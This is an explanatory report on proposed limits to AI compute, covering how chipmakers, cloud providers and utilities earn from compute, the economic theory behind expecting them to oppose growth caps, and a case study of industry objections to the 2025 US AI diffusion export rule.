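# Chipmakers, Cloud Providers and Electric Utilities as Opponents of Limits on AI Compute

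## Who sells computing power for AI, and what can be limited

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. They measure it in operations, chips or hours of chip time. Most of it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Its suppliers include chip designers such as Nvidia, chip manufacturers, cloud providers that rent out machines, and electric utilities. Many of these firms are volume sellers, meaning that their AI revenue depends mainly on how much compute customers build or use, regardless of who has the best model.

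Researchers, lawmakers and some AI executives have proposed slowing AI development by limiting compute. Such a limit would affect the companies that supply compute as well as AI developers. The effect on each supplier would depend on what it sells and which quantity the limit restricts.

### Where a developer's dollar goes

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to the company's stock market filing,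 as reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

A cloud provider sells access to working machines over a period of time, so its income lasts as long as the contract. That income depends more on delivering the machines than on how much the customer uses them. Anthropic has promised three cloud providers at least about $276 billion, with $121.3 billion going to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the providers deliver that capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is less firm. It rents machines for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's filing quoted by Willison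 (2026).

A typical data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment draws about as much power as 800,000 American homes. It costs the cloud provider $38 billion to build and fill and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI combines these into a yearly cost of $8.5 billion by spreading the up-front cost over the life of the equipment and adding a return on the capital. Servers account for about 60% of that yearly cost. Electricity accounts for about 7%, on Epoch AI's assumptions about prices and usage. The other 33% or so covers networking, the building, cooling, land, maintenance, staff and taxes. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the servers last only three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Anything the developer pays above the yearly cost is extra profit for the cloud provider.

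The money spent on servers goes to the chip designer and to the firms that build servers around its chips. Epoch AI assumes in its model that every server is a GB200 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 of Nvidia's AI chips. Nvidia is paid when a customer buys its chips, and for the most part it earns nothing more while they run. Google and Amazon also design AI chips and install them in their own data centers, so each is both chip designer and cloud provider.

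Broadcom, another chip designer, has also recently taken on the risk that a customer will fail to pay. Three banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Dina reports that Broadcom will absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic defaults.

Nvidia has no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs), makes the processors and packages them with memory. Memory makers supply the high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and, according to Epoch AI, feed it data quickly. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that foundries and memory makers each receive roughly 3–4% of a data center's capital cost, or $1–1.2 billion per gigawatt, according to the Investing.com article *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

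Epoch AI finds a less even split, with memory accounting for 63% of the cost of AI chip components in late 2025 and TSMC's silicon and packaging together accounting for 28%. The two estimates are hard to reconcile on whether the foundry or the memory maker gets more, but in both, the two businesses depend on sales of new chips. Spending on AI chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

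The 7 cents pays for electricity, which the power company can profit from selling for as long as the machines run. It can also profit from building substations and lines for new data centers, because a regulated utility may earn a return on the capital it invests in them, known to regulators as its rate base.

A limit on growth would affect companies that sell equipment more than those that sell its use. If the number of AI chips in operation stopped rising, cloud providers could keep renting out computing power and utilities could keep selling electricity at about the present level, but Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers could sell only replacements.

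### Training, capabilities R&D and inference

Training compute is the computing power used to produce a model. During training, chips process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

Capabilities R&D covers all experiments and training aimed at more capable models, including tests of new methods, the generation of training data, and models that a developer never releases. The final run that produces a released model is a small part of this. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and about 10% of that went to final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The share was about 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Final runs probably account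 for a somewhat higher share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

The split of compute between R&D and serving customers (inference) varies by company and year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Most R&D compute seems to go to capabilities. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

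The same chips can usually do all of this work, because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers. The same power line can also supply any of it. For example, in May 2026 SpaceX was using Colossus II, a data center it has in Memphis, to train its own model, Grok 5, while renting part of the center's capacity to Anthropic, according to the filing Willison quotes.

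Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A large training run also needs very fast connections between its chips. An owner can therefore switch a big training site to inference fairly easily, while small clusters in many places are much less useful for training a frontier model. Better methods of distributed training, which spread one run across several sites, would make those clusters more useful for training.

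Training a model and running it are also hard to separate inside a developer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the results, so much of the training consists of running the model. A developer may also train a model on its exchanges with customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore count running models inside a company as capabilities work when it is done to advance capabilities, and they concede that a precise definition is hard to give.

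### Five kinds of limit

Proposals to "limit compute" can restrict quite different quantities. The examples in the table are invented.

| Limit | Quantity it restricts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Export limit | Advanced chips, or access to them, going to given countries or buyers | Sellers may ship at most 50,000 advanced chips a year to Country X. |
| Growth cap | The rise in frontier training compute from one year to the next | A developer may use at most 50% more compute for frontier training than it did last year. |
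| Total compute cap | All AI compute, including inference | A developer may operate at most 1.2 million AI chips, for any purpose. |
| Allocation limit | The share of a developer's compute that goes to capabilities R&D | A developer may devote at most 60% of its compute to capabilities R&D. |
| Construction moratorium | New data centers, or their connection to the grid, for a set time | The county will approve no new data centers for two years. |

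*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) discusses some related measures that fit between these categories. One is a fixed ceiling on training, stated in FLOP, the number of calculations in a training run. (FLOPS means calculations per second and measures hardware speed.) A fixed ceiling stays the same until someone revises it, whereas a growth cap lets training compute rise by a permitted amount each year. Another measure is a quota on chip production. It would work much like a total compute cap, but regulators would apply it at the factory.

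A growth cap can be narrow or broad. A cap that counted only the final training run for each released model would have covered about $0.5 billion of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute in 2024, and would have let a developer expand its experiments without limit. A cap that counted all the compute used to develop frontier models would have covered nearly ten times as much. Either version could severely constrain developers, because training compute for frontier language models has been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it grows by a factor of four to five a year, though with limited data after early 2025.

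Even the broad version would directly restrict only part of the market. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all five divided their compute about evenly between R&D and inference, as OpenAI did, frontier R&D used less than a quarter of the world total. That share could rise, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry overall. A worldwide cap on total compute, by contrast, would affect every buyer.

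Officials would also check these limits in different ways. They can look for exported chips at the border and new data centers at the planning office, and they can estimate total compute from chip counts. None of these checks would show what the chips were used for, but an inspector enforcing a growth cap or an allocation limit has to know which work was capabilities R&D. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that companies should regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors verify the reports.

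### One data center under different rules

Suppose a developer rents a single data center in the United States with one million chips and uses no other chips. This year, half the chips train frontier models and half serve customers. Assume that all the chips are equally powerful and run all year, and that the developer does no other R&D. All five invented rules apply.

Next year the developer wins more customers, so it installs another 400,000 chips in an empty hall that already has power and uses them all for inference. This brings its total to 1.4 million chips, which exceeds the total compute cap. The growth cap allows the expansion because training compute has not risen, and the allocation limit allows it because the R&D share has fallen from 50% to 36%. The moratorium has no effect because the hall is already built and connected. Nvidia could therefore sell these 400,000 chips under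 a growth cap but not under a total compute cap.

Suppose instead that the developer adds no chips but moves 300,000 existing ones from serving customers to training. Training compute rises by 60%, which breaks the growth cap, and the R&D share reaches 80%, which breaks the allocation limit. The move breaks neither the total compute cap nor the moratorium. The volume sellers have little at stake in the short run, because Nvidia sells no additional chips either way and the cloud provider collects the same rent.

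A third plan is to double the whole operation in a new building, with half the chips still on training. The growth cap, the total compute cap and the moratorium would each block this plan, but the allocation limit would allow it because the R&D share stays at 50%. The export limit doesn't affect any of the three plans, because no chip goes to Country X. It would apply if the developer put the new building there.

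### What is in force

No government had a growth cap in force as of early December 2026, but export limits and local construction moratoria do exist. The US government's AI diffusion rule of 2025 was a short-lived export limit. Allocation limits have so far only been proposed. Larsen and Dean suggest a 15% cap, while *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests minimum shares for outside customers and for safety work.

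In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown of frontier AI development, saying America must stay ahead of China (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed a legal "speed limit" on the use of AI to build more capable AI. As of 3 December the only version in operation was a 14-day one inside Anthropic, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*). The newest proposal, a California bill that State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would cap the compute that large developers use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The legislature has not adopted it.

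## The argument that firms paid by volume will oppose limits

Few volume sellers have said publicly what they think of a growth cap. The case for expecting them to oppose one rests mainly on how they earn their money:

1. A volume seller's AI revenue depends on how much compute customers build or use.
2. A limit on compute reduces that amount.
3. The lost revenue is large and falls on a small number of firms.
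4. When a policy would cost a few firms a lot each, they organize against it.
5. Volume sellers will therefore oppose limits on compute.

Economists developed most of this reasoning long before AI, for industries such as housebuilding, oil and trucking.

### Demand for chips comes from demand for AI

Nvidia fits the first premise well. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centers.

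The customers who fill those data centers want chips only because they want to train and run models that somebody will pay for. Economists call this derived demand, which Marshall explained in *Principles of Economics* (1890) using the example of bread. Bakers want flour mills and ovens only because people want bread. An oven maker therefore has reason to worry about any rule that restricts baking, even if the rule never mentions ovens.

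AI developers need chips, memory, buildings and electricity together, so a fall in AI development would hurt the suppliers of all four. Firms in different industries therefore share an interest in how much AI their customers build.

Many inputs also have more than one use. Marshall calls the total demand for such an input "composite". The uses compete for the input, but a seller can supply any of them. AI chips are used for both training and inference, so a rule that restricts training removes only part of the demand for them.

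### Why a few large losers organize

Groups with a shared interest often fail to act on it. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If lobbying defeats a rule, everyone the rule would have hurt benefits, including those who paid nothing toward the lobbying. In a large group, each member does best by letting others pay, so often nobody does. In a small group, one member may stand to gain so much that it will pay for the whole campaign itself.

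Suppose a cap would cost chip sellers $10 billion, and a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by five percentage points. If one seller would bear 60% of the loss, or $6 billion, the campaign would save that seller an average of $300 million (5% of $6 billion). It would therefore pay the full $50 million even if no other firm contributed.

Suppose the same cap would also bring benefits worth $10 billion, spread equally over 100 million people. A campaign that raised the cap's chance of passing by five percentage points would be worth $500 million to them together, but only $5 to each. None of them has reason to pay for the campaign, and collecting a dollar from each would be difficult.

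Olson argued that most industries have few enough firms to organize without much trouble. He noted that 153 of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry had fewer than 20 members. A very large firm with an interest of its own may not need an association, and Nvidia could be in that position when a rule mainly affects AI chips.

The evidence for Olson's theory is mixed. *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, a study of industry associations, found that they were more likely to be politically active in concentrated industries, where a few firms make most of the sales. Other researchers have found little support for the theory in business political activity and suggest that individual firms also lobby for benefits that they alone would receive.

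Olson also thought this advantage had limits. A single industry tends to do well on questions that matter mainly to it, because it is often the only organized group involved. On questions that divide the whole country, it has to deal with labor unions and other large organizations. A technical export rule probably belongs with the narrow questions. A national cap on AI training would attract far more attention, so chip sellers might organize against it and still lose.

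### What industries want from regulation

Olson's theory does not specify what an organized industry will ask for. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He listed four favors industries seek from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, rules affecting substitutes and complements, and price-fixing. He thought firms often prefer barriers over subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy.

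A complement is a product that increases demand for another product. In Stigler's examples, butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread, and airlines supported federal subsidies for airports. AI models and data centers are complements to chips and electricity. On this theory, volume sellers should want the government to encourage model training and data center construction, and a growth cap would restrict model training. The theory also allows for limits that a volume seller would welcome, such as a rule a chip designer might support because it kept a competitor's chips out of its market.

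Stigler accepted that governments sometimes force regulation on an industry, but he considered such cases exceptional. Later scholars have disagreed. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that businesses persistently oppose costly rules and often lose. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, writes in the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, 2022) that industries often, and perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, and that they usually have a prominent part in shaping it once it exists. He thinks one reason they resist is that they have spent years learning to deal with the existing rules.

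Peltzman saw this in 1970–71, when he worked on President Nixon's economic staff. His committee wanted to let trucks and railroads compete more freely. The truckers and their union, who stood to lose, lobbied hard against the plan, while the railroads and their customers, who stood to gain, did little. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, told the committee to drop the plan because most members of Congress had truckers and a union branch in their districts.

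Ford took up the same reform after becoming president in 1974, and Congress passed it within a few years. By then inflation was high and the government was paying billions to cover railroad losses. The truckers' case supports the premise that groups facing concentrated losses organize, but it also shows that their opposition can fail when circumstances change.

### A chip seller and a developer under the same cap

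A frontier developer would also lose from a growth cap, since it could not train as large a model as it wanted, but the cap would hold back its competitors too. Suppose a chip seller and a leading developer both face a rule that no developer may increase the number of chips it uses for frontier training by more than 50% a year.

The leader uses 400,000 chips for training and its only rival uses 200,000. Without a cap, each would expand to 800,000 next year. In this example, all chips are equally powerful, none wear out, and both developers buy from this one seller. In the last column of the table, a fixed ceiling, the same for both developers, replaces the growth cap.

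| | No cap | Growth cap of 50% | Fixed ceiling of 600,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's training chips next year | 800,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Rival's training chips next year | 800,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| New chips sold for training | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |

Without a cap, the rival catches up. Under the growth cap, the leader keeps twice as many training chips as the rival and saves the price of 200,000 chips. The leader might reasonably accept the cap, or it might decide that customers would pay more for the stronger model it could have trained. The seller loses 700,000 sales and gets nothing in return, because it has no lead in models to protect.

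Under the fixed ceiling, the leader is also limited to 600,000 chips, but its rival reaches the same number, so the leader has much less reason to support the rule. The seller still loses 400,000 sales. In this example, the developer's interest depends on how the rule treats its rival, while the seller's depends only on total sales.

Firms in other industries have asked for rules that burden their competitors. Lancieri and colleagues mention Hewlett Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say the companies' warnings about advanced AI could entrench their market position, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026). The growth cap in the example would entrench the leader's position but would not help a developer that was behind, so the argument does not predict that all developers will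 want a cap.

### Limits that move sales, and limits that raise prices

The seller's loss in the example depends on the assumption that developers buy nothing in place of the training chips they give up, which may well be false. They could buy inference chips instead, and if they bought 700,000, the seller would lose no sales. An export limit can also move sales, because a chip that the seller may not ship to one country can go to a buyer elsewhere, and the seller loses little while buyers are waiting for chips. An allocation limit need not reduce sales at all.

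The loss could also be larger than it first appears, because demand for inference chips depends on how useful models are to customers. If a growth cap slowed the improvement of models, customers might find fewer new uses for AI, and demand for inference chips would also grow more slowly. Nobody has tried a growth cap, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Restricting the supply of something can also raise its price. Marshall considered a strike by plasterers. Builders finish fewer houses, and buyers pay more for each one. Bricklayers have less work and may accept lower wages. Both changes leave more money for any plasterers who are still working. Marshall gave four conditions under which the price of a restricted input can rise a great deal:

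- The product needs the input, and there is no good substitute at a moderate price.
- Buyers will pay much more for the finished product rather than go without it.
- The input makes up only a small part of the product's cost.
- Suppliers of the other inputs will accept much lower prices when demand falls.

AI chips meet the condition about substitutes fairly well, at least if the limit covers every designer's chips. They do not meet the condition about cost. Epoch AI estimates that servers account for about 60% of a data center's yearly cost, so a large rise in chip prices would make AI noticeably more expensive to provide. Electricity fits the cost condition better, at about 7%, but regulators restrict what many utilities may charge.

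A chip seller could also lose more from a growth cap than from a production quota that reduced its sales by the same number. A quota would make chips scarce, so sellers might earn a scarcity rent, or extra profit from the shortage. A growth cap restricts one use of chips without limiting production, so if anything it would push chip prices down.

Even a quota would not necessarily help a firm with Nvidia's power over prices. If Nvidia could earn more by selling fewer chips at a higher price, it could do so already. It would be more likely to gain from a quota that also held back competing chip designers.

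A firm's potential loss also depends on how much it expected to sell. The growth cap in the example lets the leader use 50% more chips next year, which would be rapid growth in most industries, but a chip seller that had planned for more would still count the difference as a loss. Lost sales are unusually costly for Nvidia because its gross margin was about 75% in the latest quarter, meaning that the direct cost of its products was only about a quarter of what customers paid.

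### Nvidia's stakes in its customers

The contrast between sellers and developers is less clear when a seller invests in developers. Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to 25 October 2026, nearly 12 times as much as in the same period a year earlier (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*). It has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. Its commitment to Anthropic is worth up to $10 billion, according to the market news item *Nvidia CEO urges US-China AI coordination as $10B Anthropic tie deepens*.

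If a cap protected the leading developers from competition, Nvidia's stakes in them might rise in value. That gives it some reason to accept a cap, but probably not a strong one. Its investments in other companies came to $109.7 billion in late October, according to Webindia123's *NVIDIA's investments in other companies surge to USD 109.7 billion, revenue doubles* (2026). That total is slightly less than Nvidia's revenue for a single quarter and includes stakes in companies that don't develop frontier models. Nvidia gained a net $1.8 billion on its stock holdings that quarter, compared with $77.5 billion in operating income, which comes almost entirely from selling products.

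The investments could also make Nvidia more opposed to limits. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia is "double exposed" to a slowdown in AI spending. It would sell fewer chips, and its shares in AI companies would lose value.

Nvidia has also given credit guarantees of $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports one data center project in Ohio. If a limit left the guaranteed customers unable to pay, Nvidia might have to cover part of their debts. It has separately promised $32 billion to smaller cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out. Most of these arrangements tie Nvidia more closely to the growth of compute, so treating it as a volume seller is reasonable despite its stakes in developers.

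Google and Microsoft are harder to classify because both build AI models and rent compute to other developers. A cap could protect one part of the company and reduce the revenue of another. One cannot clearly predict such a firm's position from the argument without knowing which business has more at stake.

### Interests, sincerity and evidence

A firm's financial interest does not show that its arguments are false. Suppose a chip seller says that export limits will lead Country X to build its own chip industry. That depends on what Country X does, which researchers can study no matter who made the claim. The seller's executives may also believe it. People who want AI to spread quickly have good reason to join a company that sells AI hardware, so sincere belief and financial interest will often go together.

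Knowing a firm's financial interest is still useful, because it suggests which arguments the firm will publicize and which it will leave out. The same caution applies to developers that ask for limits. Jensen Huang, whose resignation as chief executive Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026, had suggested in July that some companies hoped for regulation to their own advantage. His suspicion does not show whether those companies are right about the risks of AI, just as Nvidia's sales do not show whether he is right.

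A policy can also suit an industry and the public at once. Stigler found that American states in the 1930s set stricter weight limits for trucks where railroad journeys were short. Trucks competed most with trains on short routes, so he took this as a sign of railroad influence. Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation that also fits his figures. States with long railroad journeys may have had fewer people per square mile, and heavy trucks are less dangerous where fewer people live.

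For the same reason, opposition to a cap is only weak evidence for the theory. A firm that simply thought the cap was bad policy would also oppose it. The evidence would be stronger if a firm's position changed with the cap's effect on its sales, for example if it dropped its objections after an amendment that protected its revenue and changed nothing else.

The clearest evidence against the theory would be a volume seller that campaigned for a cap on its own sales without getting an exemption, a subsidy or another benefit in return. Support for a mild rule would count for less if a stricter one seemed likely to pass, because on Peltzman's account firms shape the rules they cannot stop.

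It would also count against the theory if chip sellers fought an allocation limit as hard as a cap on total compute, because they would need a motive other than lost sales, such as a general dislike of regulation or a fear that stricter rules would follow. If firms facing large losses did nothing, that would be evidence against the premise that such firms organize, though a researcher would first have to check whether their trade associations were lobbying for them.

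## The 2025 AI diffusion rule and the companies that fought it

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. Nvidia, Oracle, Microsoft and the American chip industry's trade association publicly objected. The Trump administration abandoned the rule four months later, two days before companies had to start complying.

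The rule limited exports and did not restrict sales inside the United States. Even so, the companies' statements show which parts of a numerical limit on compute they opposed and which some of them would have accepted.

### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The diffusion rule required a license to export these chips anywhere and set different terms for three groups of countries, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025).

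Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could import any number of chips. BIS would normally refuse a license for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Every other country had a fixed allocation, and BIS would refuse licenses beyond it. This group included India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. A company's home country mattered as well as the location of its data center, so a Polish company needed a license even to fill a large data center in Germany.

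The rule limited imports by total processing performance (TPP), a score for how fast a chip calculates, rather than by number of chips. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. A separate limit for small orders was 26.9 million TPP, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) equates with roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. At that rate of about 15,800 TPP per chip, the 790 million came to about 50,000 chips, or half as many if each chip were twice as powerful.

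Buyers could get chips by several routes. The table shows these routes for Poland, and its last row is for a hypothetical cloud provider that owns one million of these chips worldwide.

| Who receives the chips | Limit in the rule | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers without special approval, together | 790 million TPP for 2025–27 | 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if Poland's government gave the US certain assurances | Up to 1,580 million TPP | 100,000 |
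| One small buyer | 26.9 million TPP a year | 1,700 a year |
| One company with approval for Poland only | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| One cloud provider with worldwide approval | 7% of its AI computing power | 70,000 |

Poland's allocation of 50,000 chips did not cap all of its AI compute, because small orders and chips going to approved companies did not count toward it. Ten unrelated buyers each taking 1,700 chips a year for three years would have imported 51,000 without a license, slightly more than the country's allocation. Approval was harder to get, because a company seeking it for a single country needed its government to have an arrangement with Washington, and every approved company had to meet detailed security standards.

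Cloud providers based in the United States or one of the 18 allies could seek worldwide approval. They had to keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in those countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). American providers also had to keep at least half of their advanced chips in the United States.

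An American provider with one million chips could therefore place up to 70,000 in Poland and up to 250,000 in all capped countries combined. If it doubled its total to two million, both limits would also double. The rule restricted the share of compute these companies could place abroad but did not cap their total.

The rule also treated training and inference differently, as a growth cap would have to. Approved companies needed permission from BIS to train closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, in capped countries above a threshold initially set at 10^26 operations. They could adapt such a model there with further training that took no more than 25% of the operations in the original training, and they could rent out machines for inference.

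### What the companies asked for

Oracle started its campaign against the rule before it came out. In December 2024, Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, wrote in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the draft was an even worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to let the government read private messages (Glueck, 2024). He gave more detail the following month.

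In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) argued that the draft diffusion rule would shrink the world chip market for American firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. He also argued that cloud providers use most of their GPUs for routine work such as detecting fraud, and that the draft would regulate nearly all commercial cloud computing to reach a few dangerous uses.

Glueck did accept that the government must control the use of GPUs outside the United States to develop weapons of mass destruction or frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He suggested that officials identify the data centers large enough to train such models, find out who controlled them and who their customers were, and regulate those data centers.

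Nvidia objected as soon as the rule appeared, in a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Finkle called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", said it would do nothing for American security, and accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". He proposed no amendments and said Nvidia looked forward to a return to policies like those of the first Trump administration.

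The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" in a statement quoted by the trade services company TecEx. The association also offered to work with the government on a different approach.

Microsoft waited until late February, after President Trump had taken office, to ask for changes to the rule, as GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far* points out. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, asked the administration to remove the numerical caps but keep the security standards and the restrictions on how customers could use the chips. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he also asked for more money for the Commerce Department to implement those parts. His main commercial worry was that customers in capped countries would doubt they could buy enough computing power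 in future.

Microsoft's position fits the argument about volume sellers quite closely. Smith opposed the rule's limits on how much Microsoft could sell, and supported conditions that Microsoft could probably meet. Under Stigler's theory, Microsoft may also have favored strict security standards because they could keep out smaller or foreign competitors. Smith did not give this reason and cited national security instead.

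Oracle is also a cloud provider, but Glueck objected to the security standards too. He wrote that most existing commercial data centers did not meet them and that complying would change the economics of building data centers around the world. He also rejected some officials' claim that the rule protected American hyperscalers from foreign competition.

### Lost sales

Glueck's 80% was the only estimate of lost business in these companies' statements, and he did not explain how he reached it. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the published rule, which did not limit sales to the United States or the 18 allies. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States. If other large buyers divided their spending similarly, the rule could not have closed 80% of the market.

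Smith's example also suggests a smaller loss. He had just announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's data centers in Poland, which is less than 1% of $80 billion. Spending is only a rough guide to where a company puts its chips, but if BIS had approved Microsoft as a worldwide provider, the company could probably have built this expansion well within the 7% limit.

The caps would have mattered more to companies without approval and to any country that hoped to host a very large AI data center. Even then, Nvidia could have sold many of the same chips elsewhere as long as other customers were waiting for them.

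Smith's point about customer confidence is stronger. The rule set country allocations only through 2027, and officials were to review later ones each year. A Polish company planning a data center in 2025 could not have known how many chips it could add in 2028. Some customers might have chosen another supplier for that reason, even if the cap never blocked an order.

### Buyers turning to China

In their statements, all the companies warned of losing ground to foreign competitors, and Glueck and Smith named China. Smith compared the danger to China's rapid rise in 5G telecommunications equipment. He also wrote that Beijing was already using the rule to tell other countries that the United States was an unreliable supplier, according to Semafor's *Microsoft calls for US loosening of semiconductor export curbs* (2025).

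Buyers who cannot get enough American chips have an obvious reason to consider Chinese ones. How many would switch depends on how many advanced chips Huawei and other Chinese companies could export and how well those chips worked. Smith's post and Glueck's January post include no estimates of export volume or chip quality, so the effect the two men describe is plausible, but they don't show how large it would be.

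The rule also gave large buyers a reason to avoid Chinese chips. An approved company had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips from China or other embargoed countries. A Polish data center operator that relied on Huawei would have lost the chance to buy up to 320,000 American chips. Small buyers also had little reason to switch to Chinese chips, because they could import up to 1,700 American chips a year without a license.

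The buyers most likely to turn to Huawei were therefore those that needed more than 1,700 chips a year, had no approval and were in countries that had already used up their allocations. This group could have grown as demand for AI increased, but it was much smaller than the whole market in capped countries.

### Paperwork and offended allies

The complaint about paperwork has the most support in the text of the rule, which fills 41 pages of the Federal Register (BIS, 2025). A cloud provider with worldwide approval had to pass an outside security audit every year and report the chips at each of its facilities twice a year. It also had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a data center in a new location.

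The White House said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no license under the rule, and called this an improvement on the previous system. The rule would have mainly burdened large cloud providers and anyone who wanted to compete with them.

Some of the companies' specific complaints do not match the final rule. Glueck expected companies to have 60 days to comply, but they got 120. He described the limits on small orders as country-specific, but the published rule gave each buyer its own limit. Officials may have changed the draft after hearing such complaints, or he may have misread it.

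Finkle said the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming computers. The rule did cover some gaming chips, but an exemption generally let companies export chips that were not designed or marketed for data centers, except to embargoed countries and companies based there.

Glueck and Finkle also said the government had drafted the rule without consulting anyone properly. The White House said officials had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and foreign governments. But officials invited formal public comments only after issuing the rule, and BIS received 67.

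The complaint about allies was well founded. Poland and Greece faced a cap on the chips they could buy, while Germany and France, fellow NATO members, did not. Smith wrote that leaders of partners such as Poland were asking why they were in the lower group. Their governments could double the cap by giving the United States assurances about export controls, energy and security, but they could not remove it that way.

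### The case for the rule

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the BIS announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. Officials also wanted to stop smugglers from sending chips to China through other countries, and to protect the weights of advanced models from theft. They worried that hostile governments or criminals could use such models to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

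A numerical cap can help with these aims in ways that checking individual buyers cannot. If BIS wrongly trusts a buyer, the cap limits how many chips can leak through that country. It also limits how large a training center an unreliable government can assemble.

The 50,000-chip allocation was a loose limit on AI training, because by Barnett's figures it could have been enough to train some frontier models. The separate ban on advanced training applied only to approved companies.

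Glueck thought the government was exaggerating the danger of smuggling. He argued that American cloud providers watch their GPUs closely because the machines earn them money, and that nobody could secretly remove enough chips to matter. He also pointed out that a data center large enough to train frontier models uses so much power that it is impossible to hide.

These arguments are reasonable for chips that stay in American companies' data centers. They hardly apply to chips that Nvidia or a server maker sells outright to a local company, which may have less reason to keep track of them. Smith took smuggling more seriously and wanted to keep the rule's protections against it.

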